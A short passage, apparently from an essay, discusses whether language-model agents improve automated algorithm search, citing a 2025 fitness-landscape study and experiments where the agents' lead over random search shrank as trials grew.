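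Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, offer some support for each view. They mapped the programs that six language models generated on six tasks and found rugged landscapes with many peaks, so the models' knowledge had not made the search smooth. But the landscapes differed between models as well as between tasks.

The landscape view is right in the extreme case where every component affects every other at random, but real products have more structure for a searcher to learn. Researchers could test whether understanding changes the exponent by comparing two searchers on the same product as it improves and checking whether the better one's lead grows. In Li's experiments the agents' lead over random search shrank, with random search's shortfall falling from 2.4 times theirs after 50 experiments to 1.7 times after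 100. This is a single comparison over a short stretch, but the agents seem to have had a head start rather than a better exponent.
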